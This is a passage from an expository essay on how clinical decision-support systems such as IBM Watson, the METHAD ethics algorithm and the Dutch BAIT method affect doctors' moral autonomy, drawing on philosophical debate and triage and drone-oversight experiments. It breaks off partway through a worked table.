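McDougall expected the reply that doctor and patient can bring in the patient's values when they discuss the list. She answers that those values should determine the ranking itself, not just the patient's reaction to someone else's ranking. A system that offered only one treatment would be worse still. She admits that doctors without computers often fall short of this ideal too. An oncologist who habitually starts every conversation with chemotherapy also has a fixed and hidden ranking, but it affects only her own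 patients, while Watson could spread the same ranking to hospitals on five continents.

Her remedy is "value-flexible" design, in which the system takes in each patient's values and reorders the options accordingly. She distinguishes this from value-sensitive design, an established method in which developers ask whom a technology will affect, study where people will use it, and build it to support the values they find. That method mostly looks for shared values, which would not help an oncologist whose two patients have the same tumour but want different things.

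### Di Nucci's reply and what followed

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, overlooked how machine learning on large data sets could personalise treatment, and failed to distinguish advice from decisions. The last point is his best, because Watson produced a list from which the oncologist and her patient still chose. If the 74-year-old preferred the milder treatment, the software would not stop him from having it.

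Personalisation is a weaker answer because more data on similar patients would improve the estimate of 30 months but would not show how much this man minds the side effects. According to STAT, Watson was not learning from large numbers of patients anyway. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (McDougall, 2019), McDougall protested that Di Nucci had made her sound like a prophet of doom, when she had argued that these systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

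In a later chapter with Jensen and Tupasela, Di Nucci moved closer to her position than the exchange would suggest. The three still hold that authority rests with the clinician and the patient, "at least in theory". But Watson supports a decision by proposing an answer, so a hospital can use it for anything from minor help to almost complete control. They add that once IBM ranks treatments by disease-free survival, a disputed goal of medicine becomes the default, and that a company may pick such a goal because it is easy to measure. They also criticise doctors who defend a treatment by saying that Watson recommended it, because patients can challenge their oncologist but not an algorithm they can neither see nor understand.

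Di Nucci is right that the oncologist kept her authority. But if she never noticed that the treatment ranking depended on a preference for longer life, she approved the treatment without considering whether longer life mattered most.

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes try to make the disagreement easier to settle. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy, which separates the decisional side (roughly, making up one's own mind) from the practical side (being able to act on the decision). They argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect the decisional side, and the way it produces its knowledge might affect the practical side. They also propose estimating Watson's effect on autonomy by checking value-congruence, meaning whether the treatment a patient ends up with fits their values, as researchers do when they study decision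 aids for patients.

This would improve on concordance because it compares the treatment with the patient's values instead of another doctor's choice. But it measures the patient's autonomy much better than the clinician's. In a clinic where most patients wanted to live as long as possible, an oncologist who accepted every green option without thinking would score very well.

STAT's findings also complicate McDougall's remedy. Replacing survival with quality of life is possible only if the software stores its facts and values separately. Sloan Kettering's doctors had given Watson overall preferences that already mixed their reading of the evidence, their own priorities and their guesses about what patients want. A slider could not have separated these afterwards.

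### Turning moral principles into variables

In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe the Munich algorithm, a prototype called METHAD that advises on whether to carry out or continue a treatment. An earlier program from 2006 handled only one dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment. METHAD was meant for a wide range of dilemmas, including abortion, consent in minors, and ending life support.

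The Munich algorithm is based on the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), respect for patient autonomy, and justice. The designers chose these principles because the same few factors recur in very different cases, which makes the principles easier to quantify than a full moral theory. Clinical staff, preferably together with the patient, enter twenty parameters for each case.

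METHAD's inputs for beneficence are how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely each effect is, and what would happen without treatment. Patients may differ greatly in how much they value an extra month. The patient also sets a slider to weigh length of life against quality of life. Meier and colleagues give the example of dialysis, which prolongs life but diminishes its quality. The slider comes close to what McDougall asked for, and the man with cancer could use it to change the recommendation.

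Non-maleficence covers how much the treatment might shorten or worsen the patient's life, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk. For patient autonomy, the program records whether the patient is an adult and rates their capacity to decide in four grades, from "not capable" to "fully capable". If capacity is impaired, it also records how well a written advance directive fits the present situation, or how much a relative knows about the patient's wishes. When nobody knows what the patient wanted, the recommendation should be based only on benefit and harm.

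METHAD's designers left justice out because they found no agreement on what fair distribution requires, and health systems follow different theories of it. METHAD therefore handles one patient at a time and can't help a doctor decide which of two patients should get the only available bed.

### Fuzzy cognitive maps, step by step

METHAD combines the answers with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of labelled points connected by arrows. Each point, or node, stands for a concept, such as "capacity to decide" or "beneficence". An arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. Its weight is positive if more of the first means more of the second, and negative if it means less. For instance, the arrow from loss of quality of life to non-maleficence has a negative weight. The map has 21 nodes and 54 arrows.

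The calculation starts with the values that staff have entered. Each node multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its arrow and adds the results, and an S-shaped curve then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

new value = S(weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …)

Suppose, to use invented weights, that capacity has a weight of 1.5 and adulthood a weight of 0.5 in the patient autonomy node. For a fully capable adult, the sum is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which a standard S-curve turns into 0.88. If capacity is a third of the maximum, the sum falls to 1 and the node's value to 0.73. The node passes its value along its arrows to other nodes, such as one for following the patient's preference. The program repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. The output node's final value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

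The designers can plot these values as they change. In one example, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. The output first rises sharply because the medical benefit is enormous and the risk small, then falls as the refusal takes effect, and ends up against treating. Unlike Watson's colours, the graph shows a doctor which consideration was outweighed.

A genetic algorithm learned the weights from examples, starting with random sets of weights. It kept the sets whose recommendations were closest to the desired answers, combined them into new sets, and occasionally made a random change. It repeated these steps until performance was good enough or stopped improving. Meier and colleagues preferred this method to a deep neural network partly because they had few cases and partly because ethicists could inspect the labelled nodes to see what the program had learned.

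### How closely METHAD matched the ethicists

The desired answers came from 69 cases, most of them in published casebooks. Many of the books suggested a solution. Where they did not, the Munich ethics team entered the decision it thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. The designers also added copies of the cases, changing one value at a time, so the program could learn which details mattered.

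METHAD's developers trained it on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, using three different splits and training ten models on each. When an output of 0.5 or more was counted as approval, METHAD matched the ethicists' judgement in 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the test cases, or about 17 of the 23 cases in a test set. The test figure was 92 per cent for patients' refusals of treatment and 83 per cent for withholding or ending treatment, but only 60 per cent for futile treatment. It was 27 per cent for mental health, but that figure means very little because there were only three such cases.

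Counting approvals is also a crude measure. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists said 0.6, a difference of only 0.15, while an output of 0.55 counts as right if they said 1, a difference of 0.45. On test cases, METHAD's outputs differed from the ethicists' answers by an average of 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The more serious limit is that the 75 per cent figure measures how well METHAD imitates a certain professional opinion. That is useful to know, but a doctor can't use it to tell whether the opinion is right. Meier and colleagues say that committee decisions are not morally objective and that METHAD aims to replicate what ethics committees typically advise. For some cases, the standard was the designers' own prediction of what a committee would say.

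When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do with blood transfusions, METHAD consistently rated treating them against their will 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did. It had learned from other cases to recommend treatment that offers a large gain in life with few side effects, but not that a refusal can override this. The designers reduced the error by adding more cases in which patient autonomy decides the matter. They could make this correction because almost every ethicist agrees about competent refusal. The same kind of mistake would be hard to spot in a dilemma where nobody knows the right answer, because it would look like a reasonable opinion.

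Meier and colleagues intend METHAD to be used only under supervision. They suggest it for teaching, and for informal guidance to patients and relatives in cases too minor for an ethics committee. They also imagine using it later in emergencies, when staff face more moral decisions than people can manage. This is a strange use for it, because van den Hoven singled out time pressure as one of the things that stop users from questioning a system.

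### The wider argument over ethical advisers

Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, collected the reasons for and against such tools from 44 publications. Twenty of these were commentaries and only one reported empirical research. Of the five tools they discussed, only METHAD had a working prototype. The review therefore shows which arguments have been made, and an argument is not stronger because more writers repeat it.

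Supporters mostly hope that such software could help patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Relatives often guess these patients' wishes wrongly, and supporters think software could guess better by comparing the patient with others. The best known proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, would use the patient's characteristics and surveys of treatment preferences to estimate what the patient would choose. Better guesses could also ease the burden on relatives. Other supporters point out that small hospitals and family doctors often have no ethics service to call, while a program could be available on any computer.

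Critics reply that such predictions reduce a person to social and demographic correlations, and that preferences are too unstable for any model to predict well. A tool that is right on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. It may repeat the biases in its training data, and a hospital or insurer could add others that favour its budget. Some add that software lacks empathy and handles context poorly. Relatives might also suffer more if the program contradicts them.

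The two sides are often talking about different tools. A preference predictor estimates a fact, what this woman would have wanted, and researchers could test it by asking people who can still answer. METHAD estimates what ought to happen, and there is no independent record of correct moral answers to compare its estimates with. The hope of greater accuracy therefore makes good sense for the predictor but is much harder to apply to METHAD.

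The loss of skill is the review's most important objection for clinicians' own moral autonomy. Doctors develop ethical sensitivity by working through hard cases, and critics fear that they will stop developing it if a program does the work. Supporters claim that such tools could instead strengthen ethical competence. Both are predictions, and which comes true will probably depend on how people use the tool. A student can compare METHAD's answer with her own view of a dilemma if she writes that view down first, but a tired registrar who goes straight to the number has nothing to compare it with.

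Benzinger and colleagues ran their search in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A doctor can now describe a dilemma to a general language model in her own words, including details METHAD has no field for, such as a daughter who is flying in tomorrow. The model gives her reasons, and she can argue with them. But she no longer has a labelled map showing how much weight the system gives to patient autonomy, and a developer's update could change that weight without her knowing. Fluent reasons may also make the value judgement harder to notice than a bare score of 0.7 would.

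Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, argues that clinical decision support should be "dialogical", but a conversation with a chatbot would not by itself meet his standard. He draws on Jürgen Habermas, Karl-Otto Apel and Adela Cortina, who hold that a decision gains legitimacy when the people it affects can take part and exchange reasons. In a hospital, those people are the patient, the family and the staff. A model can help them prepare for that discussion, but a doctor who has discussed a case only with the model still needs to hear from them.

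### When a built-in value limits the clinician

Every treatment recommendation rests on some value, so a clinician's moral autonomy depends on whether she can identify that value and judge it. If Watson's screen had shown that it ranked treatments by time without cancer, and that the milder treatment ranked first for quality of life, the oncologist would have learned something about the choice her patient faced. Without this information, the same ranking would have led her to overlook that choice.

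Software can have a fixed value built in and still leave a clinician's judgement intact. Suppose a hospice adopts a written rule that comfort comes before longer life, and sets its software to follow it. A doctor there knows the rule, can defend it to a family, and can argue against it at a staff meeting. The rule may limit her authority to act, but she still judges for herself whether it is a good one.

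An adjustable value does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement either. When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, the doctor may leave METHAD's slider midway between length and quality of life because she does not know what the patient would prefer. The midpoint is also a moral position, and the program will calculate with it as if someone had chosen it. It would be safer for the program to require her to enter "unknown" and then show the recommendation at both ends of the slider. If the recommendations are the same, the missing preference does not affect the program's advice, but if they differ, she knows she has to ask the family about it.

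METHAD's single output number creates a similar problem. A result of 0.8 looks like a measurement, although it combines estimates of benefit, an assessment of capacity and weights learned from 69 cases. The graph behind it is more useful to a doctor who wants to make up her own mind, because she can disagree with a particular part. She might decide, for instance, that the program gives too little weight to the patient's fear of another operation. Some designers go further and have the system present the clinician with questions instead of an answer.

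Watson's values would have been harder to describe on a label because nobody had written them down separately from the medical evidence. The most accurate label would have read, "This is what one or two oncologists in New York would do." An oncologist could treat that as a colleague's opinion, ask whether those doctors see patients like hers, and decide how far to trust them, much as Scanlon's autonomous person does with the judgement of others. The Dutch system BAIT starts from this idea and tells doctors that its advice comes from their peers' choices.

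## Dividing the decision between clinician and machine: the triage experiments

Watson and METHAD gave advice and left the choice to the clinician. A hospital could also hand part of the decision to software, for instance by letting it triage the straightforward patients while a doctor takes the hard ones. For the clinician's moral autonomy, who notices that a decision is a moral one and who then makes it matter more than how much the machine does, which is how engineers usually describe such arrangements.

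### The ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from a paper that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, published in 2000. It has ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
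5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts without involving the person at all.

The three also divided a task into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The Riyadh program automated most of the analysis but did not automate the choice of action. Watson's coloured list was at about level 3 for choosing a treatment.

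A level doesn't show who made the moral judgement, partly because people can make it long before the machine acts. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) gives the example of a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision people made before launch. A medical equivalent is an implanted defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock without anyone's approval. That puts it near the top of the scale, but the patient and her cardiologist decided in advance that she should have it. If she is later dying of cancer, the device may keep shocking her until someone realises that the old decision no longer suits her and switches it off.

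The opposite can happen low on the scale. At level 3, an oncologist who picked from Watson's list made the final choice, but the people who colour-coded the list had already judged what counted as a good result.

### Four patterns for moral decisions

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how a human-machine team divides its tasks. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO and Delft University of Technology applied the idea to moral decisions, and *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes four patterns. The machine does the main work in all four, but they differ in who notices a moral question and who decides it.

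| Pattern | Who notices the moral question | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | The human, who also supervises the work | The human |
| Supported moral decision making | The human, who watches only for moral questions | The human, after the machine explains the situation |
| Coactive moral decision making | The machine, which then calls the human | The human and the machine together |
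| Autonomous moral decision making | The machine | The machine, using values taken from people beforehand |

The first pattern needs no moral knowledge in the machine, but it is hard on the person supervising it. Someone who has too much to supervise will miss things, and someone with too little to do may get drowsy and miss them too. In both cases the machine continues without anyone deliberately making the moral decision. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that the human may then become a scapegoat.

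Supported moral decision making is meant to lighten this load. In one example, a surgical robot meets a complication during an operation. The surgeon interrupts it and, as most surgeons would, wants to repair the damage. But the repair could leave the patient with a quality of life she has said she does not want. The robot reminds the surgeon of the patient's decision and explains how each option would affect her, so the surgeon can choose with that in mind instead of acting on instinct.

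The pattern has four requirements:

1. The human must be able to recognise a morally sensitive decision in time.
2. The human must understand its moral implications well enough.
3. The machine must explain the moral context well enough for the human to decide.
4. The machine must be able to halt and resume its work at any time.

In the operating theatre, the surgeon needs enough warning to think before the damage is irreversible. She also needs to see that the repair might go against her patient's wishes, so the explanation has to include the patient's earlier decision as well as the patient's blood pressure. Halting is the easiest requirement for engineers to test, but it helps only if the patient can wait, because a haemorrhage continues while the robot is paused.

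The paper acknowledges that the robot's explanation may itself bias the surgeon. To select which facts to mention, the robot needs some model of what matters morally, and that model has values built into it even though the surgeon makes the decision. The risk is greater in the coactive pattern, where the surgeon may be doing unrelated work until the machine calls her. She then depends on the machine to detect the problem, brief her and suggest or rule out answers, and the briefing may take longer than the patient has.

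The researchers considered the autonomous pattern impossible with the technology of 2020. They offered all four patterns as illustrations and had not tested them. *A Team Design Patterns Approach to the Bias Mitigation and Data Sharing* (van Stijn, 2021) extended the method to those two problems in medical systems.

### Triage in a simulated pandemic

In November 2020, seven Dutch health professionals tried three patterns in a simulated emergency unit during a pandemic (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*). Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each took part alone for about two hours.

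Sixteen invented patients arrived in each round. The participant sent each one to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, and there were too few beds for everyone who needed one. Patients who were still waiting got worse. The participants had guidelines based on the real Dutch ones, and instructions to follow their own values where the guidelines gave no clear answer. They did one round alone and then one with each of these designs:

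- **Decision support.** The program gave statistics and advice, and the participant made every decision.
- **Dynamic task allocation.** The program kept some patients and passed the morally difficult ones to the participant, who could change the division.
- **Supervised autonomy.** The program placed every patient according to values that the participant had stated beforehand. The participant could watch and ask for explanations but could not intervene.

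The study was about meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. Roughly, it requires that people make the moral decisions and can answer for what the machine does. The researchers proposed three measures of it: whether the person feels in control, whether the team follows ethical guidelines, and whether the team's decisions match the person's values. This first study explored only the feeling of control. Participants thought aloud during the task and answered questionnaires, which the interviewer used as starting points for a longer conversation.

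### One patient under two patterns

Suppose a retired bookkeeper of 67, with no children, arrives with severe symptoms. With decision support, the participant opens the bookkeeper's card and sees her details, her chances of survival with each kind of care, and a recommendation. Ten non-experts had earlier sorted the patients as if beds were unlimited, and the program recommends their most frequent choice that is still available, such as intensive care if a bed is free. If the participant rejects the recommendation, the program explains why it did not recommend the participant's choice. The bookkeeper goes untreated until the participant decides.

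Under dynamic task allocation, the program calculates a score for her. The participant has already answered four questions about whether age, profession, gender and family situation should give a patient priority. The formula is:

score = 3 for severe, 2 for average or 1 for mild symptoms, plus or minus 0.25 for each priority

The program sends patients who score 2.5 or more to intensive care, those who score from 1.5 up to 2.5 to the ward, and those who score lower home. Suppose the participant gave priority to people under 60, medical workers and parents, but not to either gender. The bookkeeper loses 0.25 three times, so her score is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and she goes to the ward. A 40-year-old nurse with children and only average symptoms scores 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 and goes to intensive care.

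Many doctors would object if they saw these two patients side by side. The participant chose which groups to favour, but the designers chose how much each preference counted, and the published formula applies the preferences even when beds are free. The program treats a case as a moral problem, and passes it to the participant, when two patients have the same score and only one bed is left. The bookkeeper isn't tied with anyone for the last bed, so the program keeps her case unless the participant notices and takes it back. Under supervised autonomy, she would get the same score and go to the same ward, and the participant could only watch.

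The program was deliberately simple, and a better one could catch the bookkeeper's case. But any program that sorts decisions into moral and ordinary ones needs a rule for telling them apart, and a clinician who relies on that rule has given up part of her moral supervision.

### Feeling in control

The participants rated the scenario's realism at about 76 out of 100. With decision support, they generally felt in control and said their decisions matched their values. Van der Waa and colleagues give inconsistent counts of how many preferred decision support (three, five and all seven), but it was clearly the favourite. Six participants liked supervised autonomy least, and the seventh accepted it only if the human could overrule the program. Nobody felt that stating their values in advance gave them control, even those who thought the program had followed those values.

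Participants' sense of responsibility for the patients averaged 4.58 out of 5 with decision support and 4.16 with task allocation, and was lowest under supervised autonomy. With seven participants, the small difference between decision support and task allocation could easily be due to chance.

There is some reason to doubt the participants' feeling that they were in control when using decision support. When the advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign that they should change their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from ten non-experts who had not had to ration beds. These participants had a reason for relying on others, as Scanlon required, but it was false, and nothing they did during the task corrected it.

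Participants hardly read the explanations during the task, although they said afterwards that they valued them. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Another thought the advice represented other doctors and saw no need for an explanation. The researchers suspected automation bias, but the study did not test for it directly. For supported moral decision making, an accurate explanation on the screen can therefore still fail the third requirement because the clinician has no time to use it.

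Task allocation was faster, and some participants had more time for their own patients. Most struggled to keep an overview, because the program could fill a bed they hoped to use. One participant deliberately left patients to the program so that the patients would get care sooner. That may have been a sound moral judgement, since delay harmed people, but a log of who decided what would record it as the program's decision.

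The results are useful mainly as a list of things that can go wrong. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks. Everyone saw the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. One participant missed the task allocation round because of a technical fault.

### Measuring more than a feeling

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) addressed several of these problems in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. They ran the triage task with 21 participants and presented the three designs in random order. But they excluded anyone who worked in medicine or studied it, so their results concern educated laypeople in the role of doctors. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would have to ration care.

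The experiments used all three measures of control. For subjective control, participants answered questions and reviewed four of their decisions to say whether they were content with them. For normative control, a triage expert had judged which decisions complied with the guidelines. The moral control score for each decision was +1 if it was consistent with the priorities the participant had stated earlier, −1 if inconsistent and 0 if unrelated.

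Participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and complied better with the guidelines when they had decision support or divided the work with the program than when the program worked alone. When the program worked alone, they reported a lower "moral load", meaning they spent less effort on moral considerations. That might be a relief for hospital staff, but it could equally mean that people had stopped thinking about the patients.

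The measures improve on interviews, but none of them shows moral judgement directly. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that a team can comply with guidelines by coincidence. The moral measure also doesn't account for how ill the patient is. If a participant gives priority to married people, sending a married patient to intensive care counts as consistent with her values, giving him a ward bed counts as unrelated, and sending him home counts as inconsistent. She therefore loses a point for moral control if she sensibly sends home a married patient with mild symptoms.

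*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* reports a separate experiment with 72 people on a firefighting task, and its results also favoured the less autonomous machine. Participants trusted it more on moral matters, agreed with it more and had more meaningful control. Like the triage studies, the experiment used a simulation in which no one could come to harm.

### Taking options off the screen

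Designers can also limit the clinician by removing options from the screen, without letting the machine decide anything. The best evidence on this comes from outside medicine. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 280 people recruited online to oversee delivery drones in a simulation, and analysed data from 274 of them.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Towards the end of each, the drone got into trouble, for example from high wind or a failing battery, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action such as flying higher or landing. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six selectable, or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI never greyed out that action.

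People who could select only one action felt less autonomous than people in every other group. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Having four or six actions instead of two did not significantly change how autonomous people felt. The gap between one action and six widened with experience, from an estimated 0.45 points on a seven-point scale after the first video to 0.95 after the fifth, then stayed about the same.

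People whose only option was the right one chose faster and saved more drones. The other three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. In a further analysis, people with six options were about 15 percentage points behind those with two in the first round, but this gap had closed by the ninth.

Among participants with a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. The study can't show whether autonomy improved performance or repeated success made people feel more in charge, because participants learned after each video whether they had saved the drone.

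*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth et al., 2026) reports how the same 274 people judged responsibility for a drone crash. The tenth video ended in a crash whatever the participant chose. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the latter three groups did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of options. The abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI's responsibility either, but the results include a difference between the groups with one and six options.

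Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. In the last video, however, no action could have prevented the crash. Participants with six options felt more responsible than those with one, even though they had no more power to prevent it. The group with one option arguably judged its position more accurately. Participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, and it would not have saved the drone.

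This makes a feeling of responsibility a poor target for designers. The researchers warn that a company could offer "pseudo-choices" that make people feel autonomous while changing nothing. A hospital that wanted its doctors to feel responsible could add a second, useless option to every recommendation, and the doctors might take the blame for outcomes they could not affect.

### Safer decisions and weaker responsibility

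The drone experiment shows that restricting people's choices can prevent mistakes but can also weaken the responsibility that was the reason for keeping a person involved. People left with two options felt as responsible as people with six, but accuracy clearly improved only when people had no choice left. Faas and colleagues reasonably ask whether human oversight is worth requiring in such cases. They think it is realistic that a person would merely approve decisions, because European law requires human overseers for high-risk systems.

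The conflict would be weaker with an ordinary, fallible AI. If the AI sometimes greyed out the right action, anyone left with one option would be forced into a mistake that someone with more options might have avoided. The safety gain in the experiment therefore depended on a perfect AI. The loss of felt autonomy came from having no choice, so it would probably remain with a worse AI.

The correct action can be harder to agree on in medicine than it was in most of the drone videos, where the drone either crashed or it didn't. If a prescribing system blocks a dose ten times higher than any patient could tolerate, it hardly affects the doctor's moral autonomy, because she could never have defended that dose. If a program greyed out comfort care for the elderly woman with a broken hip because surgery offers better survival, it would remove an option that she might reasonably want. Designers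 can justify the first restriction with evidence about the drug, but the second also depends on the patient's values.

A hospital may still decide that some choices are too dangerous to leave to one tired person. It should then record who set the restriction and hold them responsible for it. In the drone experiment, participants with fewer options blamed the developer no more than other participants did, so responsibility is unlikely to pass to the designers unless the hospital assigns it to them.

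## Showing doctors what their peers would choose: BAIT in Dutch hospitals

Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology (BAIT), a method from the Delft company Councyl, shows a doctor what percentage of her colleagues would probably choose each option for a patient like hers. She can still choose any option, and the software carries none of them out. Dutch doctors have worked with Councyl on systems for decisions about newborn surgery, intensive care admission during the COVID-19 pandemic, and continuing or withdrawing life support. Unlike Watson, BAIT makes the source of its advice clear, but a doctor may find it hard to disagree with 90 per cent of her peers.

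### How BAIT turns choices into percentages

BAIT relies on a discrete choice experiment, a study in which people choose between options in constructed cases so that researchers can estimate the weight they give each factor. Economists have long used such experiments to predict what large groups of consumers or citizens will choose. ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues (2021), in *BAIT*, applied the method to small groups of medical experts. They describe five steps:

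1. Two to four experts define the decision, list the criteria that might affect it and set a realistic range for each. They also exclude combinations that would hardly ever occur.
2. The developers choose the type of model. They decide, for example, whether each extra week of pregnancy must count the same or may count for less as the weeks add up.
3. A larger group of experts judges the constructed cases. Software combines the criteria so that each answer gives as much information as possible about the weights.
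4. A program estimates the weights. It compares the model's predictions with the experts' choices and keeps adjusting the weights until the predictions stop improving.
5. The developers show the experts the weights and use the model to assess new cases.

The result might be an 18 per cent chance that an expert picked at random from the group would recommend surgery. On the screen, green marks the criteria that raised this figure and red marks those that lowered it. A stronger colour means a larger effect.

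Asking doctors for their rules would be simpler, but ten Broeke and colleagues point out that people find it very hard to explain their decisions, especially moral ones. A doctor may sincerely believe that a patient's age makes no difference to her and still choose differently for older patients. Machine learning would need records of many past decisions, and these can be scarce. The university hospital in Groningen sees only 10 to 20 babies a year who face the decision in BAIT's first application, according to Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025), in *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*

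BAIT's percentage describes what colleagues would choose and doesn't predict whether the patient will survive. A BAIT system can therefore correctly predict what doctors would do even when they are wrong about the patient's chances. Ten Broeke and colleagues call this danger bias carryover, because a misjudgement in the experiment can affect decisions about real patients through the software. They recommend choosing the experts carefully and, where there are enough of them, having them judge cases in pairs, such as a neonatologist with a surgeon.

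### Newborn surgery and COVID-19 triage

Necrotising enterocolitis is a severe bowel disease that mainly affects very premature babies. Some die without surgery. But up to half of the babies who have surgery die during or soon after it, and more than three quarters have lasting complications, so doctors and parents sometimes choose comfort care instead.

In the Groningen pilot, two surgeons and two neonatologists selected 14 criteria, and 15 experts each judged 35 constructed cases. The model's predicted percentages differed from the experts' actual choices by 4.5 percentage points on average, but it was tested on the same cases used to estimate its weights. The parents' preference was the fourth most important criterion, with 13 per cent of the total importance. Its weight was 0 if the parents favoured comfort care, 1.73 if they were unsure about surgery and 2.15 if they wanted it. The experts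 therefore treated unsure parents almost like parents who wanted surgery, though few of them would have written this down as a rule.

van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023), in *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, repeated the experiment nationwide, and 62 of the 109 experts they invited took part. The outlook from the baby's brain scan mattered most, with 20 per cent of the total importance. Surgeons recommended surgery in 62 per cent of their answers and neonatologists in 57 per cent. Among the four centres with the most participants, the figure ranged from 53 to 63 per cent, but van Varsseveld and colleagues caution that one or a few people could account for the differences between centres.

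In a separate single-centre pilot, published in 2021, de Metz and colleagues applied BAIT to the triage of COVID-19 patients for intensive care. De Metz and some of the same colleagues later turned to patients already in intensive care.

### The life-support experiment in Amsterdam

Dutch doctors may withdraw treatment that they consider futile, but futility has no uniform definition. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) investigated which criteria intensivists use in practice. Six intensivists from two Amsterdam hospitals, Amsterdam UMC and OLVG, drew up a list of criteria with two specialists in choice experiments. After 23 doctors had tried a pilot version, the team discussed the resulting model at plenary meetings and revised the criteria. At the doctors' request, the team also replaced the written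 patient stories with forms that listed each criterion.

The team then invited 75 intensivists and fellows (doctors training in intensive care). Thirty-six of them (48 per cent) completed the experiment, 26 intensivists and 10 fellows. For each of 25 invented patients, they chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial period, or withdraw it. This gave 900 choices.

Age was the most important criterion. The views of the patient or family, expected heart and lung impairment after intensive care, and frailty on admission also ranked high. The expected length of further intensive care had no significant effect, although intensivists had suggested in the preparatory sessions that it would. The intensivists may have been mistaken about their own reasoning. Thoral and colleagues also raise the possibility that a long stay meant less to the participants than it would at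 the bedside, because the forms gave no diagnosis.

Doctors at the two hospitals showed no statistically significant difference in how they weighed the criteria, but with an average of 18 participants per hospital, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Intensivists and fellows did differ significantly overall, though frailty was the only individual criterion on which they still differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. One step up in frailty halved intensivists' odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it, and cut fellows' odds to about a twentieth of their previous value.

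Ten fellows are too few to support a theory about training. Most of their other weights were also larger, which in this kind of model can mean that they chose more consistently, not that they cared more about each criterion. The difference between the groups still matters for who counts as a "peer", because a senior intensivist who consults the combined model sees a percentage that partly reflects the choices of doctors in training.

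### The formula, with a patient

The Amsterdam system uses a multinomial logit, a standard formula for choices among several options. It first calculates a utility for each option, which measures how attractive the option is to the doctors:

V = constant + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

V is the option's utility. Each x is the patient's level on one of the twelve criteria, and each b is the weight of one step up on that criterion. The constant is the utility for a patient at level 0 on every criterion. Continuing treatment and the one-week trial each have their own constant and weights. Withdrawal is the baseline, with a utility of 0, so a positive weight favours treatment over withdrawal.

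The formula then converts the utilities into probabilities:

P(continue) = e^V(continue) ÷ [e^V(continue) + e^V(trial) + e^V(withdraw)]

P is the probability that a doctor from the group would choose the option, and e is a constant of about 2.718. Raising e to the power of V turns every utility, even a negative one, into a positive number. Dividing by the sum of the three options' terms makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formulas for a trial and for withdrawal have the same denominator, but each has its own option's term as the numerator.

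The example patient is an invented man of 70 who is not improving. The table gives his level on each criterion and the weights for all participants, rounded to two decimals.

| Criterion, with its levels from 0 upwards | His level | Weight for continuing | Weight for a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further stay: weeks, months | 0 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Condition: deteriorating, not improving | 1 | 1.25 | 0.28 |
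| Age: 40, 55, 70, 85 | 2 | −1.85 | −0.97 |
| Frailty score: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 1 | −1.08 | −0.32 |
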